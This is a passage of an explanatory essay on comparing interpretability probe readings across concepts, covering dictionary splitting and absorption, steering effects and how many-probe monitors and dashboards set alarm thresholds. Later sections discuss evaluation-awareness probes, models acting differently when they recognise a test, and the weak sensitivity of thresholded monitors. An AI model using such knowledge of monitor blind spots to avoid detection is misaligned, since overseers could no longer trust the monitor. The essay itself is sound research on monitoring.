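A larger dictionary may split a concept such as anger among narrower latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an ideal case in which the narrower latents share the original direction and each covers different inputs. The active latent then has the full original coefficient, so adding up the narrower latents' coefficients recovers it. However, each latent's average is lower than the original's. If anger has a coefficient of 8 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.8, but if it is split into two equally common latents, each averages only 0.4. Formality could then overtake anger in a ranking of averages just because the dictionary split anger and not formality.

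Absorption is harder to repair. It occurs when a general latent doesn't activate on inputs that a more specific latent covers. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short", because the dictionary has a separate latent for that word.

The training objective favours this. Suppose a text contains 6 units of general anger and 8 units of something specific to anger at companies, along directions at right angles. Two separate latents would have coefficients of 6 and 8. One latent along the combined direction can reproduce the same vector with a coefficient of √(6² + 8²) = 10, which uses one latent fewer and lowers the sum of the coefficients from 14 to 10. The general anger latent then has a coefficient of 0, although the text contains 6 units of general anger. Adding the coefficients of the two anger latents,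 0 and 10, also gives the wrong strength. Projecting the combined vector onto the general anger direction recovers the 6, but that is an ordinary reading, with the usual interference from overlapping directions.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these distortions become more severe as dictionaries grow. It also cites a finding that when one dictionary is twice the size of another, only a third of the larger one's latents represent new concepts, and the rest are sparser versions of concepts in the smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete set of basic units. If so, no particular size is the right one for measuring the strength of anger.

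*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a more hopeful result about dictionaries that describe every activation exactly and can't be made smaller without using more features per input. If the true features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any rival dictionary of this kind must use at least twice as many features on some input. We could then tell the right dictionary from its rivals, and so find the right coefficients. But the condition seems to fail for general and specific concepts, which are the ones that suffer from absorption, because the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Anger at companies, for example, never occurs without anger. Yao and colleagues also note that sparsity reduces the ambiguity in a dictionary's coefficients but doesn't generally eliminate it.

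Separate training runs can also produce different latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, and that each run reconstructs this component from a different set of latents. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. When they removed the dominant component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, depending on the model. The instability is therefore largely avoidable, but many published dictionaries may still have it.

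Even latents with the same direction can have different coefficients. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents with identical directions can never be active on the same input, while two with perpendicular directions can always be active together in a fixed proportion. Comparing anger coefficients from two dictionaries therefore requires checking both latents on the same texts.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

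Some concepts don't fit the assumption made so far that a stronger concept means more of one vector. Lee and colleagues list several besides the circles for weekdays. For example, language models store the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral, and an older kind of network, the GRU, stores a token's position in concentric layers.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) write a concept's contribution to the activation as ρv, where ρ is how present the concept is and v is a vector of length one whose direction depends on the concept's value. A single reading combines the two. For colour, ρ would be how much the text is about colour, and v would depend on which colour it is. In embeddings from an OpenAI model, colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century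 formed a curved line, and their order along it matched the calendar with a Spearman correlation above 0.99.

Suppose a model arranges the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, about 51° apart, and four texts each mention a different day with a presence of 8. A direction for Monday gives these readings:

| Day in the text | Angle from Monday | Reading on the Monday direction |
|---|---|---|
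| Monday | 0° | 8.0 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 5.0 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −1.8 |
| Thursday | 154° | −7.2 |

A reading of 5 on the "Monday" direction could come from a text that is strongly about Tuesday or one that is moderately about Monday. We can't tell which without a second direction, so it makes no sense to rank that reading against a reading of 5 for formality.

If two perpendicular directions in the plane of the circle give readings p and q, the presence is √(p² + q²), which is 8 for all four texts, and the angle gives the day. Real loops are less regular than this circle. Modell and colleagues found that the loops for weekdays and months in another model, Mistral 7B, bend into a third dimension, so a plane captures only part of them.

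The combined reading can't be negative, so interference doesn't average out to zero over many texts, as it can in an ordinary reading. With random interference of 0.8 in each of the two directions, texts that mention no day would have an average presence of about 1. This offset would be higher for concepts that occupy more dimensions, and one would have to subtract it before comparing them with anger or formality.

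Anger itself may have more than one direction. Shouted rage and cold contempt could have somewhat different directions, and an anger direction learned mostly from stories about rage would then give contempt too low a reading. If the contempt direction is 40° from that anger direction, a contemptuous text with a strength of 10 has a reading of only 7.7. A tenant's furious but formal letter could easily be closer to contempt than to rage.

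## Whether equal readings go with equal behaviour across concepts

Suppose the anger and formality readings of the tenant's letter measure exactly how much of each concept its activation contains. They could still be a poor guide to what the model does, because a little anger might change its writing a lot while a large amount of formality changes it hardly at all. If behaviour rises in a straight line with the reading, each concept has its own version of

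behaviour = a + b × reading

The intercept a is the amount of the behaviour at a reading of zero, and the slope b is how much the behaviour changes per unit of the reading. Equal readings go with equal behaviour at every level only if the two concepts have the same a and b.

Most studies report a correlation r instead, which is related to the slope by

r = b × (standard deviation of readings) / (standard deviation of behaviour)

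Two concepts can therefore have the same correlation and different slopes. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for both anger and formality, and both sets of readings have a standard deviation of 2. If judges' scores have a standard deviation of 1 for anger and 3 for formality, a reading one unit higher goes with a score 0.25 points higher for anger and 0.75 points higher for formality.

When we standardise both the readings and the behaviour scores, the slope of behaviour on readings equals their correlation, r. A text whose reading is one standard deviation above average then has an expected behaviour score r standard deviations above average. So if r differs between two concepts, equal standardised readings predict different standardised behaviour.

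### Readings and judges' scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares readings with behaviour for several emotions. Researchers asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending. They took readings on emotion directions and had a language model judge how strongly each response expressed the same emotions. The correlation between the readings and the judge's scores was 0.46 for valence (how pleasant an emotion is), 0.45 for depression and 0.18 for calm.

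Differences of this size can change a ranking. Standardised against ordinary text, the tenant's letter has readings of 1.0 for anger and 1.6 for formality. If the correlation with behaviour were 0.46 for anger and 0.18 for formality, the expected behaviour would be 0.46 standard deviations above average for anger and 0.29 for formality.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the correlations for valence and calm, since each would have a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05 with one response per question. Noisy scores could explain some of the gap, because noise lowers correlations. But if the true correlation were 0.46 for both, and all the extra noise were in the judge's scores for calm, noise would have to make up about 85% of the variance in those scores. More plausibly, the responses varied little in how calm they were, which would also lower the correlation. In separate interviews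 on similar topics, the model rated its own feelings as neutral, mildly negative or mildly positive in about 98% of answers.

Readings and judges can also disagree because they respond to different things. In one response, the model described something that functions like resistance but said it was not exactly distress. The judge gave the response 1.2 out of 10 for negative expression, while the depression reading was two standard deviations above average. Anthropic found that these disagreements were concentrated among responses that describe an emotion without expressing it. Anthropic's emotion directions also respond to the feelings of any character in the text, including the user. A high reading may therefore reflect what the text is about, and this could happen more often for some emotions than for others.

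Other studies compare readings with something less direct than behaviour. Karny and colleagues, for example, compared them with the level of a trait that a chatbot's instructions requested. They also asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits. The predictions differed from the rescaled readings for 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse, and they concluded that people misjudge their chatbots. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a rescaled reading corresponds to the same amount of behaviour for every trait. If a formality reading of 0.4 goes with very formal replies, a participant who predicted very formal replies was right, but the comparison would count the prediction as too high.

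A raw link between readings and behaviour can also come from differences between the prompts. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied a direction that tracks whether a gambler's gains and losses are final or exist only on paper. Across all prompts, a reading one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84 Swiss francs larger. With controls for features of the prompts, such as the sums involved, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs of prompts, the correlation between the change in reading and the change in wager was only 0.07. A comparison of slopes for anger and formality would need the same controls, because otherwise it might reflect differences between the prompts rather than between the concepts.

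### Rare behaviour and the choice of token

Correlations are hard to compare when one behaviour is much rarer than another. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether six models distinguish being evaluated from ordinary use. In every model, a direction learned from 16 pairs of prompts separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The researchers then generated three responses to each of 1,000 test prompts, and a judge scored each response from 0 to 3 for how much awareness of being tested it showed. The correlation between readings and scores had an absolute value below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the highest correlation at any layer was no higher than for random directions.

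However, at least 93.9% of each model's responses had a score of 0, which puts a low ceiling on the correlation. If a share p of responses shows a yes-or-no behaviour, even a perfect ranking has a Spearman correlation of only

√(3p(1 − p))

Olmo3-32B has the most nonzero scores, with p at about 6% and a correlation ceiling of about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, p is 0.17% and the ceiling is 0.07. Qwen3-32B's correlation of 0.188 is small, but it is nearly half of that model's ceiling of 0.39. These ceilings are approximate because they treat every response as a separate case and every nonzero score as equal. They still show why a low correlation for a rare behaviour, such as deception, doesn't mean that its readings are less informative than those for a common behaviour, such as formality.

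Readings also depend on the token they are taken from. In Nemotron3-49B, readings on the prompt's last token had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers but were close to chance in later ones. Readings averaged over all tokens also separated the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers, so reading only the last token there would wrongly suggest that the model didn't represent the distinction. The best token may also differ between concepts, so reading anger and formality at the same token could favour one of them. However, changing the token didn't strengthen the link with behaviour in this study. Even on the last token of the response, when the model had written everything the judge scored, the correlations were no higher than for random directions.

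Heidari and colleagues also steered four models by adding multiples of the direction to their activations. The largest increase in the average score ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. A direction can therefore clearly affect behaviour when researchers steer along it, even though its natural variation predicts almost nothing about that behaviour.

### Self-ratings of four states

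In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi compared readings with the model's ratings of itself from 0 to 9, a behaviour that has the same format for every concept. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After each turn, the researchers asked the model how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question so that it wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They took one reading over the response that preceded the question and another at the start of the model's answer.

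Before the question, a reading one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the concept. At the start of the answer, the figure was 0.33 for wellbeing, 0.27 for interest and 0.09 for the weakest concept. These figures are averaged over the eight models and adjusted for changes over the conversation. So at the start of the answer, a wellbeing reading two standard deviations above the mean predicts a rating 0.66 standard deviations higher, while an equally high reading on the weakest concept predicts a rise of 0.18.

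Readings and ratings could move in opposite directions. Over the ten turns, readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations, while the ratings for all three rose. Both readings and ratings rose for impulsivity.

Asking the question also changed the readings. Readings at the start of the rating differed from those at the start of the model's next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response shifted them just as much, so the effect doesn't depend on asking about feelings. These standard deviations are for readings without the question; readings after it varied only about a fifth as much, so the same shift would be about 15 of their standard deviations. A standardised reading therefore needs reference readings from the same kind of token, after the same kind of message.

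The ratings were not specific to their own concepts. The rating was most closely associated with its own concept's direction in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, and picking one of the four directions at random would give 8 on average. Wellbeing accounted for 5 of the 9, and the other three concepts for 4 out of 24 combinations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest reading and only 0.10 with the wellbeing reading.

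Overlap between the directions explains little of the variation in how closely one concept's rating followed another's reading. The cosine between the two directions accounted for about 3% of it, and the correlation between their readings accounted for about 11%. The ratings were somewhat specific to their own directions, more so than after Martorell and Bianchi shuffled the directions among concepts. But a high rating for "happy" doesn't show that the happiness reading is high rather than the interest reading.

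The ratings could be at fault rather than the readings, and the study's validation tests give this some support. The researchers instructed each model to respond in, for example, the happiest or the saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and took readings on the response. The readings differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations, but the typical difference between the two extremes ranged from 2.0 standard deviations for one concept to 6.7 for another. If the instructions produced equally strong behaviour for every concept, a difference of 2 standard deviations would cover the whole range for the first concept but less than a third of the range for the second. Standardising therefore doesn't seem to have given these four concepts a common unit, although the instructions may have worked better for some concepts than for others.

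### Steering with equal steps

Researchers can compare directions causally by steering the model along each one by the same amount. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study its preferences among 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, and turned the choices into Elo scores. Elo scores come from chess, where the gap between two players' scores predicts how often each will win.

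They then took readings while the model processed the name of each activity. Across the activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. To test for a causal effect, they steered along 35 emotion vectors, one at a time, on half of the activities. Each step was half as long as an average activation. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model evenly split between two activities would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

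Emotions whose readings predicted preferences also tended to change preferences when researchers steered with them. Across the 35 emotions, a reading's correlation with Elo and its vector's steering effect were themselves correlated at 0.85. This is good evidence that the readings are related to the model's choices, but it doesn't show that equal readings have equal effects, because a reading's correlation with Elo doesn't depend on how many units separate a liked activity from a disliked one. Steering steps of equal length for "blissful" and "hostile" had effects that differed by a factor of about 1.4.

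A single shared direction could also produce much of the 0.85 correlation. Suppose the model's choices depend only on pleasantness, the main axis along which emotion vectors vary, and not on the rest of each vector, which distinguishes "blissful" from "proud". If a vector points strongly towards pleasantness, its readings will then predict preferences well and steering along it will have a large effect. A vector nearly at right angles to pleasantness will have readings that predict preferences poorly, and steering along it will have little effect. The researchers also chose the 35 emotions to cover both positive and negative links with preference, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation.

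Differences between concepts are clearer in studies that measure a separate behaviour for each. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model along directions for personality traits and had it complete a standard personality questionnaire. Scores rose almost linearly with steering strength for every trait except "dependable", which levelled off. The study suggests that training had already made the model conscientious. In that case, another unit of "dependable" would have little effect because the behaviour was already close to its maximum.

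In the largest comparison, *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to adopting the persona of a caring peer, on the same 50 prompts and at many strengths. For each of 1.4 million responses, a judge decided whether the steering was too weak to produce the concept, successful, or so strong that the model no longer answered the prompt coherently. The strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts. For some concepts, steering went from too weak to too strong within a small range of strengths, while for others the change was gradual.

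The success rate across all the strengths tested also depended on the type of concept. With difference-in-means directions, it was 9% to 12% for formatting features such as emojis and capital letters, and 21% to 30% for features such as asking a question or giving a warning. Working strengths may vary partly because the vectors differ in length, since the study's strength setting multiplies the raw vector. But length doesn't explain why the range of working strengths was wide for some concepts and narrow for others, relative to the size of the strengths in it.

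Fan and colleagues excluded from their analysis combinations in which the unsteered response already showed the concept, such as an academic tone in a summary of an academic paper. This makes sense for measuring the effect of steering, but the excluded cases reflect differences in the intercept a, which matter for comparing readings. For example, a model that writes formally by default can produce formal text even when its formality reading is low for that direction.

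The researchers also trained a predictor that uses the activations at the first few tokens of a response to tell the three outcomes apart. With difference-in-means steering, its F1 score, averaged over the outcomes, was about 0.80 on the concepts used in training and 0.72 on new ones. Much of the relation between activations and behaviour therefore carries over from one concept to another, which gives some hope for a common rule. But the predictor relies on many measurements, including how the effect of steering spreads through later layers, so its success doesn't show that a single reading would be enough.

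### The same step in different situations

A concept doesn't have one fixed slope either, because the effect of a step depends on what the model was about to do. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. In the Llama model, this raised the share of these answers by 44 percentage points on questions where its wrong answers varied between samples, but by only 5 points where it repeated the same wrong answer. A random direction that did equal damage to neutral text raised the share by 7 points on the first kind of question. A model whose wrong answers vary is therefore easier to move in any direction, but the "I don't know" direction moves it much further.

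The effect can even reverse. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a steering vector built to favour correct answers in a Gemma model. The vector pushed the model towards whichever answer was already more likely, even when that answer was wrong. If anger and formality behave like this, their slopes depend on which texts researchers use, and a comparison on complaint letters may not hold for chat messages.

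Steering can also change later readings without changing anything a judge notices. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* steered models towards mathematical concepts, then took readings while the unsteered model reread the resulting text. In the larger model, steering moved the concept's own reading in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts. In one test, however, the reading rose by 0.21 standard deviations while a judge saw no difference in 95% to 98% of comparisons. Steering also moved the readings of other concepts. When the researchers steered texts about one concept towards a broader one, the broader concept typically ranked only 17th to 48th among 136 concepts by how much its reading moved. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering can likewise change the probability of other concepts whose representations are entangled with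 the target.

### Accurate probes with weak effects

Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of probing and steering shows why even a very accurate reading may not measure causal strength. A high anger reading, for example, does not necessarily mean that anger is having a large effect.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first carries anger and affects what the model writes. The second has no effect on the writing, but it picks up the same background noise as the first. A good probe subtracts some of the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction might be (0.74, −0.67). Activations of (8, 0) and (0, −8.9) then both have readings of about 6, but only the first leads to angry writing. Steering along the probe is also inefficient, because each step of length one moves the first entry by only 0.74 and also moves the second, which has no effect on the writing.

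Real probes show a similar pattern. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering with detection for truthfulness and sentiment in three models at ten depths, giving 60 combinations. In 59 of them, steering favoured directions closer to the difference in means than detection did, and in 55 of those 59, the range of best directions for steering didn't overlap with the range for detection. At the main layer, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means.

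The table compares the two concepts. "Effect" is the steering effect of a direction close to the best probe, divided by the steering effect of the difference in means, when both do equal damage to neutral text. In the main experiment, the probe and the steering used different texts. The last column comes from a repeat with matched texts.

| Concept | Model | AUROC of best probe | Effect, main experiment | Effect, matched texts |
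|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.96 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.96 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.97 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.98 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.97 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.98 | 100% | 54% |

In the main experiment, the probes detect truthfulness and sentiment almost equally well, but the truthfulness directions have much weaker effects. Treating equal readings as equal causal strength would therefore overrate truthfulness. The geometry explains most of this mismatch. The probes for the two concepts had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, and pushes could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard within the limit on damage.

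With the matched texts, the effects for sentiment fall sharply, and in two of the models the gap between the concepts shrinks or disappears. The 130% for Gemma arises mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt weakened the difference in means, not because the probe direction became stronger. So the evidence that probes can have weak effects is solid, but it doesn't show that truthfulness probes are generally weaker than sentiment probes.

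Using the difference in means for every concept doesn't equalise the effects. With similar damage to neutral text, this method raised the log-odds of positive over negative words by 0.85 in the Llama model, but raised the margin of true over false answers by only 0.33 on a comparable logarithmic scale. In the Qwen model, the two effects were nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.60. The ratio between two concepts' effects can therefore differ between models.

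### The missing test

No published study appears to test directly, across many concepts, whether equal standardised readings predict equal behaviour. Steering studies vary the strength of an intervention instead of comparing natural readings. Studies of natural readings cover only a few concepts or report correlations without intercepts.

1. Choose 50 or more concepts of different kinds, and standardise their readings on one set of reference texts, with the same layer and token positions.
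2. For each concept, collect new texts with standardised readings of about 0, 1, 2 and 3, and have the model continue each text several times.
3. Have judges rate how strongly each continuation expresses the concept, and convert the ratings to percentiles among human-written texts of the same type.
4. Fit a separate intercept and slope for each concept, and check whether they differ by more than sampling error would produce.

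If the intercepts and slopes were nearly equal, a standardised reading of 2 would mean about the same for anger as for formality, and researchers could rank concepts without calibrating each one. If they differed widely, each concept would need its own calibration curve. The test would need about 700 texts per concept to distinguish a standardised slope of 0.3 from one of 0.4. Expressing the ratings as percentiles would make equal ratings equally rare across concepts, but not necessarily equally intense.

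Some of the data needed to test this may already exist. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) built directions for 240 character traits and had a judge score responses from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed each trait. Researchers could compare those scores with readings, but they would need to exclude the responses used to build the directions, because including them would make the link look too strong. They would also need responses that show each trait moderately, because the study's instructions either encouraged or discouraged each trait.

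## What follows for dashboards and monitors with many probes

A company that runs many probes on one model can display the readings for a person to compare, or set an alarm that triggers some action, such as a review by staff, when any probe's reading exceeds that probe's threshold. People misread displays when they make comparisons that the numbers don't support, such as assuming that the longest bar marks the strongest concept. Alarms don't have to rank concepts, but each added probe is another chance of a false alarm.

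### Early dashboards

In *The System Model and the User Model* (2023), Viégas and Wattenberg proposed dashboards that would show how a chatbot represents itself and the person using it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) describes a prototype called TalkTuner. Linear probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama 2 model's activations, and the display updated these estimates during the conversation. Users could change an estimate and see how the answers changed. In a study, the 19 participants generally liked seeing the estimates, felt more in control and noticed biased answers.

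TalkTuner mostly leads users to compare values within one attribute, such as whether the model represents the user as a teenager or an adult. Karny and colleagues' 2025 display puts different personality traits side by side, each on its own rescaled range. Anyone who sees 0.5 for formality and 0.4 for empathy will probably conclude that the chatbot is more formal than empathetic, but the numbers show only that formality is closer to its own maximum.

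### Sadness and joy in a system card

Probe readings also appear in system cards, the reports AI companies publish about testing a new model. For the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked the model questions about its own circumstances and took readings at the last token before each reply. The researchers subtracted the average activation on simple factual questions, then averaged the readings of related emotions into six clusters: sadness, tranquility, urgency, joy, anger and fear. They took the same readings on prompts in which a user expresses mild distress, and on 90 of the original questions reworded positively.

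| Prompts | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (the zero point) | 0 | 0 |
| Model's circumstances, positive wording | 0.007 | 0 |
| Model's circumstances, normal wording | 0.014 | −0.004 |
| User in mild distress | 0.043 | −0.028 |

The card is not entirely clear about whether the last row gives the readings or their differences from the normal wording, but the order within each column is the same either way.

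Comparing numbers within a column is fairly safe, because the offset cancels. For example, we can say that sadness is higher when a user is distressed than when someone asks the model about itself, provided the prompts don't differ in other ways that affect the reading.

Comparing numbers within a row is harder. On questions about the model's circumstances, the sadness reading is slightly higher than on factual questions and the joy reading is slightly lower, but this doesn't mean the activation contains more sadness than joy. If the uncentred readings on factual questions were 0.02 for sadness and 0.10 for joy, the readings on questions about the model's circumstances would be 0.034 and 0.096, and joy would still be much higher.

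Nor does the table establish which emotion changes more. Between the normal questions and the distressed user, sadness rises by 0.029 and joy falls by 0.024, but the two clusters may have different units. Averaging can create such a difference even if every emotion's readings have the same standard deviation σ. If a cluster contains k emotions whose readings correlate with each other at ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

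σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

If six emotion scores each have standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of 0.91σ when the correlation between each pair is 0.8, and 0.65σ when it is 0.3. The average for a cluster of near-synonyms therefore varies about 1.4 times as much as the average for a looser cluster.

Anthropic also compares models, and concludes that Mythos Preview represents its circumstances less negatively than earlier models do. Part of the evidence comes from comparing prompts within each model. In most of the other models, questions about the model's circumstances gave sadness and joy readings similar to those for a distressed user, whereas in Mythos Preview sadness was clearly lower on the questions about itself. Multiplying all of one model's readings by a positive constant doesn't change which prompt has the higher reading, so this contrast holds despite some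 differences in units. But whether two readings count as similar depends on the unit, so it would help to divide each gap by that model's own spread on similar prompts.

The contrast could also be due to Mythos Preview representing distressed users more negatively than earlier models do. To check, Anthropic took readings on a set of demanding tasks. Mythos Preview's joy reading was about as high on questions about its circumstances as on these tasks, while the other models' joy readings were notably higher on the tasks. This supports Anthropic's interpretation, but only if the tasks are an equally neutral comparison for every model.

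Probe readings also depend on when they are taken. Anthropic warns that they reflect the immediate context and upcoming text more than any lasting emotional state. In one word-by-word display, a positively worded question about the conversation ending raised the pleasantness reading while the model processed the question, but the difference had disappeared by the token that opens the reply. A dashboard with one number per conversation could show either result, depending on the token its designers chose.

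### A different zero point

In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic kept the six clusters but changed the questions and plotted the results with user distress as the zero point. Applying both zero points to the April figures for Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of zero point affects the results.

| Zero point | Sadness about its circumstances | Joy about its circumstances |
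|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.014 | −0.004 |
| User distress | −0.029 | 0.024 |

The same activations make the model's representation of its circumstances look mildly negative when factual questions are the zero point and positive when prompts from distressed users are. The June card describes the emotion representations as "generally positive across our questions", but on the plotted scale this means only that they are more positive than on prompts from distressed users. That is a low standard, and every model in the chart meets it, with sadness, fear, anger and urgency below zero and joy and tranquility above.

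The June card is more cautious about comparing models. Anthropic advises comparing readings for two types of prompt within one model, rather than comparing the size of readings across models. It calculates the vectors the same way for each model, but has no robust evidence that they have the same implications for welfare, in size or even in direction.

In another June result, the readings became more positive when the prompt opened with a greeting explaining that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. Anthropic notes that this fits the positive feelings models report about its welfare work. A more sceptical explanation is that training has taught the model to respond positively when it recognises a welfare assessment. The greeting may also signal that the person asking isn't in distress. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by trying an equally friendly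 greeting that doesn't mention welfare, and by putting the welfare greeting before unrelated questions.

Later cards may rely less on this kind of chart. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no separate section on emotion probes in its welfare assessment, though the assessment may still use them elsewhere. For the November card on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a different kind of scale to measure awareness of being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI investigator examines each transcript with tools for reading the model's internals, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the internal state to a concrete choice the model makes. Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos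 5.1.

This scale uses the same written definition for every internal state and every model, so a 6 is meant to mean the same thing throughout, but that depends on the judge applying the definition consistently. cheema objects that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common the awareness is, and that the card gives little or no estimate of how it changes behaviour. A score of 6 shows a connection to some choice, which could be as minor as a change in tone.

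### The highest of many readings

Some displays pick out the concept with the highest reading. With many concepts, that reading will be high even on a text that contains none of them. If the readings for 171 emotions are independent, normally distributed noise, the highest is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above average. The reading for an emotion chosen in advance would be that high on only about one neutral text in 290.

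Designers can correct for this by comparing the top reading with other top readings. For each reference text, they standardise all the readings and record only the highest. The display then names a top concept only if its reading exceeds, say, 95% of those recorded values. For 171 independent readings, the cut-off would be about 3.4 standard deviations. Readings of related emotions rise and fall together, so the real cut-off is probably lower. Measuring it on reference texts accounts for this correlation.

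Ranking raw readings makes the problem worse, because directions with a wide spread come first too often. Suppose 170 noise readings each have a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 2. The noisier one will be highest on about 9% of neutral texts, compared with 0.6% if all 171 had the same spread.

Ranking concepts by how well they predict something requires similar care. Anthropic measured how closely each emotion's readings tracked Mythos Preview's preferences among 3,600 tasks. The highest correlations were 0.50 for "awestruck", 0.49 for "amazed" and 0.47 for "infatuated". With so many tasks, chance is very unlikely to produce correlations this large, but the gaps between the three are too small to give their order much weight. The ranking also depends on what the model is asked. When Anthropic asked which task seemed most helpful, the top emotion was "desperate",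 at 0.48, and none of the original three stayed in the top three.

In smaller samples, selecting the largest of many correlations can account for more of its size. For the June card, Anthropic correlated 57 emotion readings with the model's ratings of its own circumstances, and the largest correlations were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". The ratings came from repeated interviews on at most 41 questions. If the repeats added no new information, there would be only 41 independent cases, and the largest of 57 unrelated correlations would typically be about 0.40 in size. The evidence is probably stronger than that, since interviews do vary, and pleasant emotions mostly had positive correlations and unpleasant ones negative. Shuffling the ratings between whole questions, rather than between single interviews, would show how large a top correlation to expect by chance.

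### One threshold for each probe

To set an alarm threshold, engineers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and take readings on texts known to be harmless. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the reading that 1% of those texts exceed. On ordinary text, anger readings in the running example average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and formality readings average 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5. If both sets of readings follow normal distributions, the 1% thresholds are about 10.7 for anger and 6.8 for formality. The tenant's letter, with readings of 8 for anger and 5 for formality, triggers neither alarm.

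The thresholds compensate for the different offsets and units, so the two alarms are equally likely to go off on harmless text, but one is more likely than the other to catch real cases.

False alarms accumulate as probes are added. If 20 independent probes each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance that at least one goes off on a harmless text is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If 171 probes each go off on 1% of texts, independently of one another, at least one goes off on 82% of texts. Probes for related concepts often go off together, which lowers this combined rate. For 20 probes at 1% each, it can be anywhere from 1%, if they all go off on the same texts, to 20%, if no two ever go off on the same text.

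The simplest correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of probes. To keep the combined rate of 20 probes at or below 1%, each probe gets a rate of 0.05%, which raises its threshold from 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations above the average for harmless texts. This makes the probes much less sensitive. If texts containing a concept have readings that average 3 standard deviations above those of harmless texts, with the same spread, the higher threshold reduces the share caught from 75% to 39%.

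If the probes overlap, this correction is stricter than necessary. Engineers can instead standardise all 20 readings, take the highest for each harmless text, and set a single threshold that 1% of these maximums exceed. This is the same calculation as for the top concept on a display, and it sets the combined false-alarm rate at 1% rather than below it. However, a probe with a long upper tail on harmless text may cause most of the false alarms. Engineers can first convert that probe's readings to a scale with a shorter tail, or give it its own threshold.

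Using the maximum also reduces the number of texts needed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number m of independent harmless cases for setting a threshold with confidence 1 − δ that the true false-alarm rate is at most α:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With as few texts as possible, the threshold is the highest reading among them. It is too low only if none of the m readings falls in the top α of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, a rate of α = 5% requires 59 texts, 1% requires 299, and 0.05% requires 5,990. Setting 20 separate thresholds at 0.05% therefore requires about 20 times as many texts as setting one threshold for the maximum at 1%, even if all the probes use the same texts.

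### Repeated chances in one task

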